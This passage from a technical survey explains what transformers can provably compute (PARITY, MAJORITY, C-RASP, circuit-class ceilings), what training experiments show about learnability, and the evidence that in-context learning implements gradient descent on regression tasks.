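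They also proved that one layer is not enough to compute PARITY. The proof counts how many single-bit changes would alter the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. For PARITY this average is $n$. For MAJORITY on five bits it is only $60/32$, about 1.9, because a change matters only when the vote is 3 to 2. In a one-layer transformer, each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of the softmax fraction and one of two to the denominator. Each coordinate of a head's output at the last position is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The MLP and the output layer then apply a fixed set of polynomial comparisons to these functions. A known theorem about such comparisons limits the average to roughly $\sqrt{n}$, which allows MAJORITY but rules out PARITY.

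### Programs that compile to transformers

Writing out weight matrices is laborious, so theorists have designed programming languages whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. RASP, from 2021, has instructions that select positions and average over them, and others that operate on each position separately. PARITY is easy to write in RASP, but Chiang and Cholak point out that this doesn't prove that a transformer for PARITY exists, for two reasons. RASP averages evenly over the selected positions and ignores the rest, whereas a softmax gives every position some weight. RASP also inserts its position-by-position operations into the network without building them from MLP units.

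C-RASP is a more limited language without this gap. Yang and Chiang's *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows how to compile its programs into softmax transformers. The only way to move information between positions in C-RASP is to count how many positions so far meet a condition. A program for MAJORITY has three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ones}(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = 1\,] \\
\text{zeros}(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = 0\,] \\
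\text{answer}(i) &= \text{ones}(i) > \text{zeros}(i)
\end{aligned}$$

The transformer computes each count with a head that attends equally to all positions so far. At position $i$, the head returns the count divided by $i$, and comparing two such fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. Programs can also count the results of earlier counts, which takes one more layer for each level. For instance, to check that brackets are properly nested, a program can mark every position where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones. It then accepts the string if it made no marks and the two totals are equal at the end.

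Every C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer, so transformers can compute anything that C-RASP can express, including MAJORITY. Chiang and Cholak's network shows that transformers can also compute PARITY, which no C-RASP program can.

### Ceilings from circuits and formal languages

Theorists prove upper limits on what transformers can compute by translating them into older models of computation. The star-free languages are sets of strings that can be defined by the order of their symbols, without cyclic counting such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Each class contains the one before it.

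| Class | Ceiling for | A task inside | A task outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions only, no position encoding | Does the string contain a 1? | Is the string's length even? |
| AC⁰ | Hard attention in both directions | Is the string's length even? | MAJORITY |
| TC⁰ | Softmax attention, with a number of bits of precision proportional to $\log n$ | MAJORITY and PARITY | Does a path connect two points in a graph? (conjectured) |

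"Hard" attention here means that a head reads only the position with the highest score. The last entry in the table depends on an unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Such conjectures can turn out to be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved a different conjecture on which many other hardness results depended.

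An upper bound on what transformers can compute may include tasks they can't do. Altabaa and colleagues give the example of approximate majority, where at least two thirds of the bits are the same and the network has to tell whether those are ones or zeros. Circuits in AC⁰ can do this, but no transformer with hard attention can. Transformers of the type in the first row, however, recognize exactly the star-free languages.

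### Assumptions that reverse the result

Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that hard-attention transformers cannot compute PARITY. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the first layer's heads attend to them, then repeats this for later layers. On long enough strings, the output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Flipping any of the other unfixed bits changes the correct answer but not the network's output. The argument does not apply to softmax attention, which can read every position at once. Transformers can provably compute PARITY under a different mathematical model of a transformer.

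Numerical precision matters just as much. If a network rounds the result of every arithmetic operation to a fixed number of bits, its ceiling drops from TC⁰ to AC⁰, and MAJORITY becomes impossible. The 1,001-bit example shows why: with eight binary digits after the point, a margin of 0.0005 rounds to zero. In the other direction, unlimited precision can make a task suspiciously easy. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, considers palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. One layer can add up the differences between matching bits, giving each pair a tenth of the weight of the one before:

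$$(a_1 - b_1) + \tfrac{1}{10}(a_2 - b_2) + \tfrac{1}{100}(a_3 - b_3) + \dots$$

The sum is zero only for a palindrome, so a small MLP can finish the task. But in a string of 200 bits, the middle pair changes the sum by only $10^{-99}$. If the network has far fewer bits of precision than the string has symbols, its width (the number of values it keeps at each position) has to grow as a power of the string's length.

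An existence proof can be almost trivial if it lets the transformer's width grow with the input. A wide enough transformer can copy the whole string to one position, where the MLP can compute any function of the $n$ bits by universal approximation. An unrestricted position encoding could even let a transformer solve a problem that no algorithm can solve in general, by recording at position $n$ whether the $n$-th computer program ever stops running. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) ask that every construction state which parts depend on the input length and how hard those parts are to compute.

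All these theorems are about transformers that answer in a single pass. The limits no longer apply if the transformer can first write intermediate tokens and read them back. For PARITY on 10110, it could write the parity so far after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each new token depends only on the last one written and one input bit. With enough such tokens, transformers are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can.

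That result does not cover efficiency. The original proofs simulate a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape one cell at a time, so an ordinary program of $t$ steps could take about $t^2$ tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, reduced this to about $t \log^2(n+t)$. Ignoring constant factors, a program of a million steps on a short input would need about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. Their version with ordinary tokens and no extra components uses hard attention and a width that grows as $\log^2 n$.

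### A lookup that counting cannot do cheaply

Two models of a transformer can compute the same functions but differ in the size they need to do so. Every softmax transformer with fixed precision, attention to earlier positions only and no position encoding has an equivalent C-RASP program. The standard translation lists every possible value of the network's activations, so the program can be exponentially larger than the network. Altabaa and colleagues proved in 2026 that for some of these transformers, every equivalent program must be exponentially larger.

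The task is to look up a value. The input lists $2^m$ items, each with a different key of $m$ signs, such as $(+,-,+)$, and a value of $+1$ or $-1$. A query at the end repeats one of the keys, and the network has to return that item's value.

A single softmax head can do this with only $m+2$ numbers per position. It scores each item by the dot product of its key with the query, multiplied by $\tfrac12\ln(3m)$. With $m = 3$ there are eight items, and each sign in an item's key that differs from the query divides the item's attention weight by 9. The matching item gets 42% of the attention and the other seven get 16% in total. The query token gets the rest but adds nothing to the output. Even if all seven have the opposite value, the output has the right sign, because 42% is more than 16%.

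C-RASP has to do its counting before it knows the query. Write $L = 2^m$ for the number of items. There are $2^L$ ways to assign values to them, and the program must be able to tell all of these apart, since some query would expose any two that it confused. A program with $s$ counts, each between 0 and $L$, can distinguish at most $(L+1)^s$ cases. Therefore

$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}.$$

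For $m = 10$, the program needs at least 103 counts, while the softmax head needs a width of 12. For $m = 20$, the program needs at least 52,429 counts and the head a width of 22. The same reasoning applies to transformers whose heads always spread their attention evenly, and Altabaa and colleagues saw a matching gap in trained networks. C-RASP describes how heads count but not how they choose what to read based on its content, so a theorist who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that lookup is hard for transformers.

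### Using capacity proofs to study trained networks

An upper bound can rule out an explanation of a network's behavior without anyone inspecting the network. If a one-layer transformer gets PARITY right on every string of up to 20 bits, it cannot have learned a procedure that works at all lengths, whatever its training data. This holds only if the network fits the theorem's assumptions about attention, precision, width and intermediate tokens. Strong bounds are also scarce for softmax transformers with several layers. Kozachinskiy explains that these transformers can simulate a type of circuit, and that proving limits on such circuits seems to require a breakthrough in complexity theory.

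Constructions can guide the study of trained networks. Yang and colleagues describe their collection as a library of idealized circuits that can guide the analysis of existing models. The MAJORITY construction, for example, gives a reason to search a trained network for a head with nearly even attention and an output proportional to the share of ones. Finding such a head would be evidence about how the network works, which the proof doesn't provide. PARITY has constructions with two, three and four layers, and the proofs don't indicate which, if any, a trained network would resemble. The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent also began with hand-built weights, which researchers could then compare with trained ones.

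## Training experiments on tasks known to be representable

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but only an experiment can show whether training finds them. In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues used such experiments to test seven theories of transformer ability. They worked out which of 19 tasks each theory predicts to be easy or hard, then compared these predictions with how trained networks performed.

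Four of the theories use classes from the proofs above: star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰ and C-RASP. MPC (massively parallel computation) treats transformer positions as machines with unlimited computing power that can exchange only limited messages. BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) limits how much information can pass from the start of an input to the rest. Only sensitivity, the seventh theory, concerns learning. It predicts that a task is hard if its average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes that alter the answer, grows in proportion to the input length.

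### Three tests of seven theories

The tasks include MAJORITY and PARITY, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. Altabaa and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- Learning in distribution. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch at each of six input sizes from 8 to 256, and tested it on new examples of the same size. They varied the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536 and used five random seeds.
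- Length generalization. They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. Three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five seeds gave 135 networks for each version of a task.
- Pretrained models. They gave five language models released between 2024 and early 2026, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a description of each task and three solved examples. They turned off step-by-step reasoning, because the theories are about answers given in a single pass.

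A network counted as solving a task at a given size if its normalized accuracy reached 90%. For most tasks, normalized accuracy is $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For PARITY, $b$ is 50%, so a network needed 95% accuracy. A task counted as easy if at least one network solved it at the largest size. For length generalization, that network also had to solve the task at every smaller size.

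The table gives the number of correct predictions.

| Theory | In distribution | Length generalization | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
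| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

Sensitivity has smaller totals because it applies only to functions of random bits, not to brackets or graphs. The last row gives the baseline score from calling every task hard. TC⁰ and MPC scored slightly below this baseline in distribution, and all seven theories scored below it on the pretrained models.

Across the seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right in distribution, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. The six wrong "hard" predictions were all for the tasks MAJORITY, lookup by position and one-hop induction.

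The scoring favours "hard" predictions because they count as right whenever training fails, whatever the reason. An "easy" prediction is right only if suitable weights exist, training finds them and the data are sufficient. Many "easy" predictions also come from upper bounds such as TC⁰, so they mean only that the theory does not rule the task out. Some failures were partial. When the task was to match brackets with no limit on nesting depth, networks succeeded with up to 64 pairs, but the task counted as hard because they failed at 256.

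### Why PARITY failed and one-hop induction succeeded

Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all led to the correct prediction that PARITY would be hard, but the limits they describe do not explain the failure, because an upper bound does not rule out success on eight-bit strings. With strings of that length and 65,536 training examples, the five networks were right on only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their own training data. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each appeared about 256 times in the training set, and the networks had in effect failed to memorize a table with 256 entries.

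The results for one-hop induction went against the prediction from C-RASP. The task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. For "c a d b a", the answer is "d". C-RASP can count how often each symbol has followed "a", but those counts don't show which symbol followed it most recently, and Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do the task at every length. A softmax head can choose what to read by its content, as in the lookup task described earlier. Trained networks learned one-hop induction at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding generalized from length 32 to 256. Networks succeeded at following two such links in a row only at size 8, and never succeeded with three.

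This success shows that a theory of transformers should include attention that depends on content. It does not refute a theorem, because Altabaa and colleagues scored each theory by its abstract model, whether or not a proof connects that model to the transformers they trained.

The networks also could not learn to determine whether a list of links in a graph contained a particular link. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every link as matching or not. With these changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best reached 87%. The result shows that a small transformer can represent and learn the lookup, but not whether the new order or the added labels mattered more, since both changed at once.

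The appendix reports that GPT-5, when allowed to reason with medium effort before answering the same prompts, solved most tasks up to size 128, including PARITY and graph paths. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of lookup. The researchers attribute the bracket failures to the answer format, which required a list of every legal next token after each part of the string. In binary addition, GPT-5 used up its token allowance on 3% to 25% of the problems, depending on the format. The researchers counted these as errors, but excluding them would not have changed any grade.

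### Sharp minima

Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining the PARITY failure. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed this theory in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, which studies how the loss changes around weights that compute a function correctly. Small changes to the weights barely affect the loss in a flat minimum but greatly increase it in a sharp one.

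Let $T_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, where 1 and −1 are the two answers. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by adding a random change $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the weights and averaging the squared change in the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\,\bigl(T_{w+\Delta}(x)-T_w(x)\bigr)^2.$$

They proved that for any $\rho$, however small, and long enough inputs, this average is at least roughly $s_n/n$, where $s_n$ is the average sensitivity for strings of length $n$. The proof requires the network to be wide relative to its depth. For PARITY, $s_n = n$, so the bound is about 1, the value the average would have if the changed network output 0 for every string. For MAJORITY, $s_n$ grows only as $\sqrt n$, so the bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

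This happens because the margins described in the previous section are tiny, and layer normalization has to magnify them by dividing by a very small number. A slight change in the weights makes that number larger, so most of the magnification is lost. A network that is almost exactly right will still fail on PARITY at some length, which makes length generalization especially difficult.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and two less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At 25 bits, sharpness rose sharply when the loss on PARITY fell to zero. When the transformers wrote out the parity after each bit, each step had low sensitivity, and sharpness stayed low even at length 300. This may partly explain why reasoning helped GPT-5. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning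 in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, including multiplication and finding paths in graphs.

The theorem doesn't explain why networks failed on eight bits, because it concerns the limit of very long inputs. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes, as Hahn and Rofin acknowledge. Their measurements at 25 bits come from 39 runs that did learn PARITY, so training can sometimes reach a sharp minimum.

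*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn every function that computes the parity of some subset of $n$ bits in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, although a ReLU network with width proportional to $n$ can compute any of them. The result guarantees only that at least one of these functions is hard to learn, so most could be easy. It also does not cover training on random batches, which is the usual practice.

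### Training data beyond a network's reach

The training data can also be an obstacle. Ye and colleagues explain why training an $L$-layer transformer on graphs whose diameter exceeds the $3^L$ limit pushes it towards a shortcut instead of the general algorithm for finding connected points.

The algorithm spreads information along links. If each point has a record of all the points within $r$ links, an attention layer can compare two points' records and copy one point's record to the other point if the records overlap. They overlap when the points are at most $2r$ links apart, and the copied record reaches another $r$ links, so the range triples to $3r$. The range starts at 1, which covers direct links, and grows to 3 after one layer and 9 after two. The shortcut is to treat two points as connected if both have many links, which often works in random graphs.

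Ye and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer with no negative weights that treats all points alike, that the weights split into two parts. One part passes information along links. The other implements the shortcut by adding up information from the whole graph and sending the total to every point. If two connected points are 12 links apart, the algorithm in a two-layer network cannot reach from one to the other. Only the shortcut can then raise the score for "connected", so gradient descent strengthens it. Training on pairs of points with no path between them weakens the shortcut, because it wrongly classifies some of those pairs as connected. Which effect is stronger depends on the mixture of graphs in the training data.

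Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved as this analysis suggests. After training on random graphs of 20 points, they were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, they got almost none completely right, even though the longest path in each chain has nine links, which is within the limit. Networks trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less did generalize to the chains.

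Training on graphs that were too easy also failed. A one-layer network, whose diameter limit is 3, could not handle longer paths after training on graphs of diameter up to 2. When the training set included graphs of diameter 4, the network had trouble learning the algorithm at all. Training worked best with graphs up to the limit but not past it, though a small share of larger graphs did no harm.

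### Stuck at letter frequencies

A network can also get stuck on a task that needs only the current token. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s switches symbol 90% of the time. The best predictor, a bigram model, gives 90% probability to the other symbol and has a loss of 0.33. A unigram model uses only overall frequencies, so it gives each symbol 50% and has a loss of 0.69.

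A one-layer transformer can represent the bigram model, but Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention with Markov* that such networks often got stuck at the unigram model, while deeper ones reliably learned the bigram model. They proved that the unigram solution can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. *Local to Global* (2024) restates the exact condition for a chain that switches from 0 to 1 with probability $p$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $q$. The bad minimum exists if $p+q>1$ and the network uses the same weights to embed tokens and to produce logits. A global minimum at the bigram model exists for all $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1.

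A stripped-down model gives some intuition for this condition. Let $s$ be 1 if the current symbol is 1, and −1 if it is 0. Let the logit for "1 comes next" be

$$b + e\,a\,s,$$

where $e$ is the embedding weight, $a$ is the output weight and $b$ is a constant. For the string that switches 90% of the time, the best value of $ea$ is about −2.2. If the weights are shared, $a = e$ and the product is $e^2$, which is never negative. At $e=0$ the model predicts only frequencies, and any change to $e$ makes it favour repeating the current symbol, which raises the loss. In the full transformer, the MLP layer can reverse the sign, so good weights do exist, but training may not get to them.

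### Shortcuts to automata

Training led the Markov chain networks to a worse solution than they could represent. It can also find weights that almost always give correct outputs on inputs like those seen in training but fail on unfamiliar ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied finite automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states, whose state can change with each input symbol. PARITY is an automaton with two states, odd and even, where each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

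An automaton processes 100 symbols in 100 steps, but a transformer with a few layers cannot do that many steps in sequence. Liu and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. Shortcuts always exist, because a network can combine the effects of the symbols by the pairing method described earlier, which needs a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. PARITY needs one layer if the MLP can grow with the input length, because attention can count the ones and the MLP can store whether each possible count is odd. This does not contradict the proof that no fixed one-layer transformer computes PARITY at every length.

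The researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of length 100. They reported the best of 20 runs, and its accuracy on new strings was above 99% for every automaton, including PARITY. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued. The networks saw at most a million strings out of at least $2^{100}$, so they could not have memorized the answers.

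The solutions were fragile, however. Accuracy on PARITY fell when the share of ones in test strings was above or below the 50% used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. A network that counts ones and then looks up the answer would be expected to fail in this way. About 96% of random 100-bit strings contain between 40 and 60 ones, so training includes few examples with counts far above that range. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the number of ones, which supports this explanation, but they do not claim that the networks use the same steps as their constructions. A recurrent network, which updates a state after each symbol, kept perfect accuracy in these tests, as did a transformer they trained to write out intermediate states and favour nearby tokens.

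### Recovering a rule that training left out

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether networks learn only what resembles their training data. The experiment used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once by the same local rule. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The rule is a table with eight entries, and Gray removed all direct training on one of them.

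Suppose the missing entry is 111, for which the correct answer is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods therefore get the missing entry wrong.

The training data still contained indirect evidence of the missing entry. The two-layer transformer had to predict four successive rows, using its predictions for each row as the input for the next. If it wrongly gave 0 for 111, it would make mistakes in the following row, where some of the affected cells had labels. Gray checked that two rows always contain enough information to determine the missing entry and that one row never does.

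After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the entry. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. With a more complex rule and 8 of its 32 entries hidden, success depended on the indirect signal. All 10 runs succeeded when gradients could flow through the predicted probabilities from row to row, 1 of 10 succeeded when the predictions were rounded to 0 or 1 at each step, and none succeeded when the network predicted a single row.

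The result shows that training can find a rule that fits the data as a whole, even where judging by similarity would give the wrong answer. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theorem, because the rule depends on only three bits however long the row is. The hidden entry was "never seen" only in a narrow sense, since the visible data determine it.

For some simple networks, training succeeds almost exactly when the network can represent the task. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power $k$. Such a network can represent an arithmetic task of the form $ma+nb$ only when $m+n=k$. All 510 runs on tasks the network could not represent failed. Of the 75 runs on tasks it could represent, 74 succeeded, and the other succeeded after longer training.

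### What a failed run can show

Results on PARITY vary widely between experiments. Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed at 8 bits, some of Hahn and Rofin's succeeded at 25, and Liu and colleagues' best networks exceeded 99% accuracy at 100. One difference is that Liu and colleagues gave a label after every bit. The first label depends on one bit and the second on two, so the network also trains on easier versions of the problem. Liu and colleagues also found that transformers could fail at a related task, tracking the order of five objects, when too many of the intermediate labels were missing.

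Results on finding paths in graphs differ in a similar way. Altabaa and colleagues gave their networks a list of links and asked about one pair of points at a time. These networks could not learn to find paths even in graphs of 8 points. Ye and colleagues gave theirs a table of links and a label for every pair of points, and these networks were almost perfect on random graphs of 20 points.

Stopping training too early can also make a task look impossible. Earlier experiments had suggested that two-layer transformers with one head per layer could not use more than one previous symbol when learning Markov chains from the prompt. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained such networks for longer in *Transformers on Markov data*, and the networks learned chains in which each symbol depends on the previous four. With three layers, they learned chains in which each symbol depends on the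 previous eight.

Results also depend on the random seed. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports large differences in length generalization between five runs that had the same data but different starting weights. A training method that works 45% of the time will fail in all five runs about one time in twenty, so five failures are weak evidence that a method never works. In Altabaa and colleagues' length test, only one of the 135 networks matched a single type of bracket at unlimited depth up to size 256, and it used a start marker and no position encoding. If the test had left out that setup or used one fewer seed, the task could have been classed as hard.

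Grading by the best run can make success look more dependable than it is. MAJORITY passed the length test, but *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83% to 91% on it over 20 seeds, at about ten times the longest training length. Accuracy reached 100% on a much less sensitive task, outputting the first bit of a string.

A failed training run is evidence about one combination of network, data, labels, training time and seed. It cannot show that no suitable weights exist, which would require proving an upper bound on what the network can represent. Accuracy on the training data helps to locate the cause of the failure. If a network fits its training data but fails on longer inputs, it has learned a different function that matches the right one on the training data. If it cannot fit the training data even though suitable weights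 exist, as with PARITY on eight bits, the problem is that training does not find those weights.

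## Comparing in-context learning with gradient descent

In-context learning is when a model uses examples in the prompt to answer a new query, while its weights stay the same. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model that continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". In late 2022 several groups proposed that the model's layers do this by running gradient descent on a much smaller model held in the activations. The proposal began with simple regression problems, but researchers soon extended it to pretrained language models, where the evidence is much weaker.

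### One attention layer as one gradient step

In the regression version, the prompt lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = wx$, and then a query $x_q$. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, the rule is $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6.

The loss is the squared error of a guess $w$ on the $N$ examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One gradient step subtracts the slope of $L$, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, from $w$. Starting from $w = 0$, this gives

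$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, this is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the prediction at 3 is 3. Least squares, which finds the $w$ with the lowest squared error, gives $w = 2$ and predicts 6, so one step has moved the prediction halfway to the least-squares value.

The prediction after one step can also be written as

$$w_1 x_q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl(\frac{\eta}{N}\, y_i\Bigr)\,(x_i x_q),$$

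which has the form of attention. Let each example be one token that contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$. If the head's QK weights pick out the $x$ part, the score between the query and example $i$ is $x_i x_q$. If its OV weights pick out the $y$ part and multiply it by $\eta/N$, the head adds up exactly this sum. In the example the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the output is $0.6 + 2.4 = 3$. When $x$ is a vector, the product $x_i x_q$ becomes a dot product and the argument is the same.

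The head has to use its scores directly, a simplification known as linear attention. With a softmax, it would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 5% and 95% and output a weighted average of the values. If the values were 2 and 4, doubling the query from 3 to 6 would double the linear head's prediction but move this average only from 3.9 to 4.0.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, published this construction in a form that also allows several steps. Their layer updates the examples along with the query, subtracting the new prediction from each $y_i$. The targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and a second layer with the same weights fits what remains: it adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2) = 0.5$ to $w$, which makes 1.5. A stack of $K$ layers can therefore take $K$ steps, although no layer ever stores $w$ itself.

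Around the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, constructed a gradient step for transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers. They also constructed one for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. These results are all about what transformers can represent.

### Transformers trained on regression

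Garg and colleagues had already shown that training finds some good solution. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on prompts generated by random linear functions of 20 inputs. Twenty examples determine such a function exactly, so least squares has no error after seeing them. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. It could not have been recalling functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2.

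Similar average errors are weak evidence of a similar algorithm, since two procedures can be equally accurate on average and disagree on every prompt. A large difference in error is stronger evidence that the algorithms differ. Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with several simple methods, one of which estimates the weights by averaging $y_i x_i$. This is one gradient step from zero with a step size of 1. It did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer was not just taking that step.

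Using functions of eight inputs, Akyürek and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of several textbook methods on the same prompts. A 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most revealing, because many sets of weights fit them perfectly. With two inputs and the single example $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 2$, for instance, the first weight must be 2 but the second can be anything. Least squares, by convention, picks the smallest weights that fit, here $(2, 0)$, and the transformer's predictions followed the same convention. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the transformer most closely matched ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

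The best-matching algorithm also changed with depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close to it. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

von Oswald and colleagues could test their construction more directly, because it fits in one layer and its weights can be compared with trained ones. They trained a single linear-attention layer on functions of ten inputs with ten examples per prompt, and chose the step size of the construction that gave the lowest loss. The two made almost identical predictions. Their weights also matched after a correction for scale, which is needed because multiplying one weight product by a number and dividing the other by it changes nothing. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either.

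The trained layer and the construction also failed in the same way. Their errors rose equally on inputs from a wider range than in training. When the researchers applied each update repeatedly, both quickly diverged. When they shrank the updates to 75% of their size, both improved steadily for 50 steps. Shared failures are better evidence than shared successes, because many procedures get ordinary prompts right. Together with the matching weights, these failures make a strong case that this small layer takes a gradient step.

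Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their predictions matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j,$$

where $X$ contains all the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose $XX^\top$ has size 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma = 0.1$. The inputs shrink to 60% of their length in the first direction and 90% in the second, so the two sizes become 1.44 and 0.81. Gradient descent converges faster when such sizes are nearly equal.

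The evidence for GD++ is weaker than the evidence for the single layer. To match a five-layer network, the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer, and these ten adjustable numbers make the algorithm easier to fit to a network's predictions. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss, except for some random seeds. Different runs may have found different solvers, or the same solver with its scale divided differently among the layers. The match was also worse with softmax attention and layer normalization.

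Ordinary prompts put $x_i$ and $y_i$ in separate tokens, whereas the construction puts them in one. A two-layer network trained on ordinary prompts matched one step of gradient descent instead of two. Just before the network's loss fell, the first layer's output at each $x_i$ became sensitive to the next token, $y_i$. The researchers took this as a sign that the first layer copies $y_i$ into the token holding $x_i$ and the second layer performs the gradient step.

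### What training provably finds

Two papers from 2023 replaced part of this experimental evidence with proofs. Both study one linear-attention layer trained on random regression problems. Let $N$ be the number of examples in each training prompt, $M$ the number in a test prompt, and $\Lambda$ the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. At the lowest possible loss, the layer predicts

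$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Bigr), \qquad \Gamma = \Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the inputs. The bracket on the left is a gradient step from zero. Multiplying it by $\Gamma^{-1}$, known as preconditioning, gives each direction its own step size. With ten independent inputs of variance 1 and ten examples, $\Gamma$ is 2.1 in every direction, so the best step size is about 0.48.

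*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that these weights minimize the loss. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training reaches them from a suitable starting point, if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and has unlimited data. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) characterizes the best single layer for a different distribution of data. Claims about this simplified model's capacity, learnability and mechanism have all been proved.

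The results for deeper networks are more limited. Ahn and colleagues proved that, under restrictions on the weights, certain points where the gradient of the loss is zero correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Training might not end at such a point, although their three-layer networks did learn weights of the predicted form.

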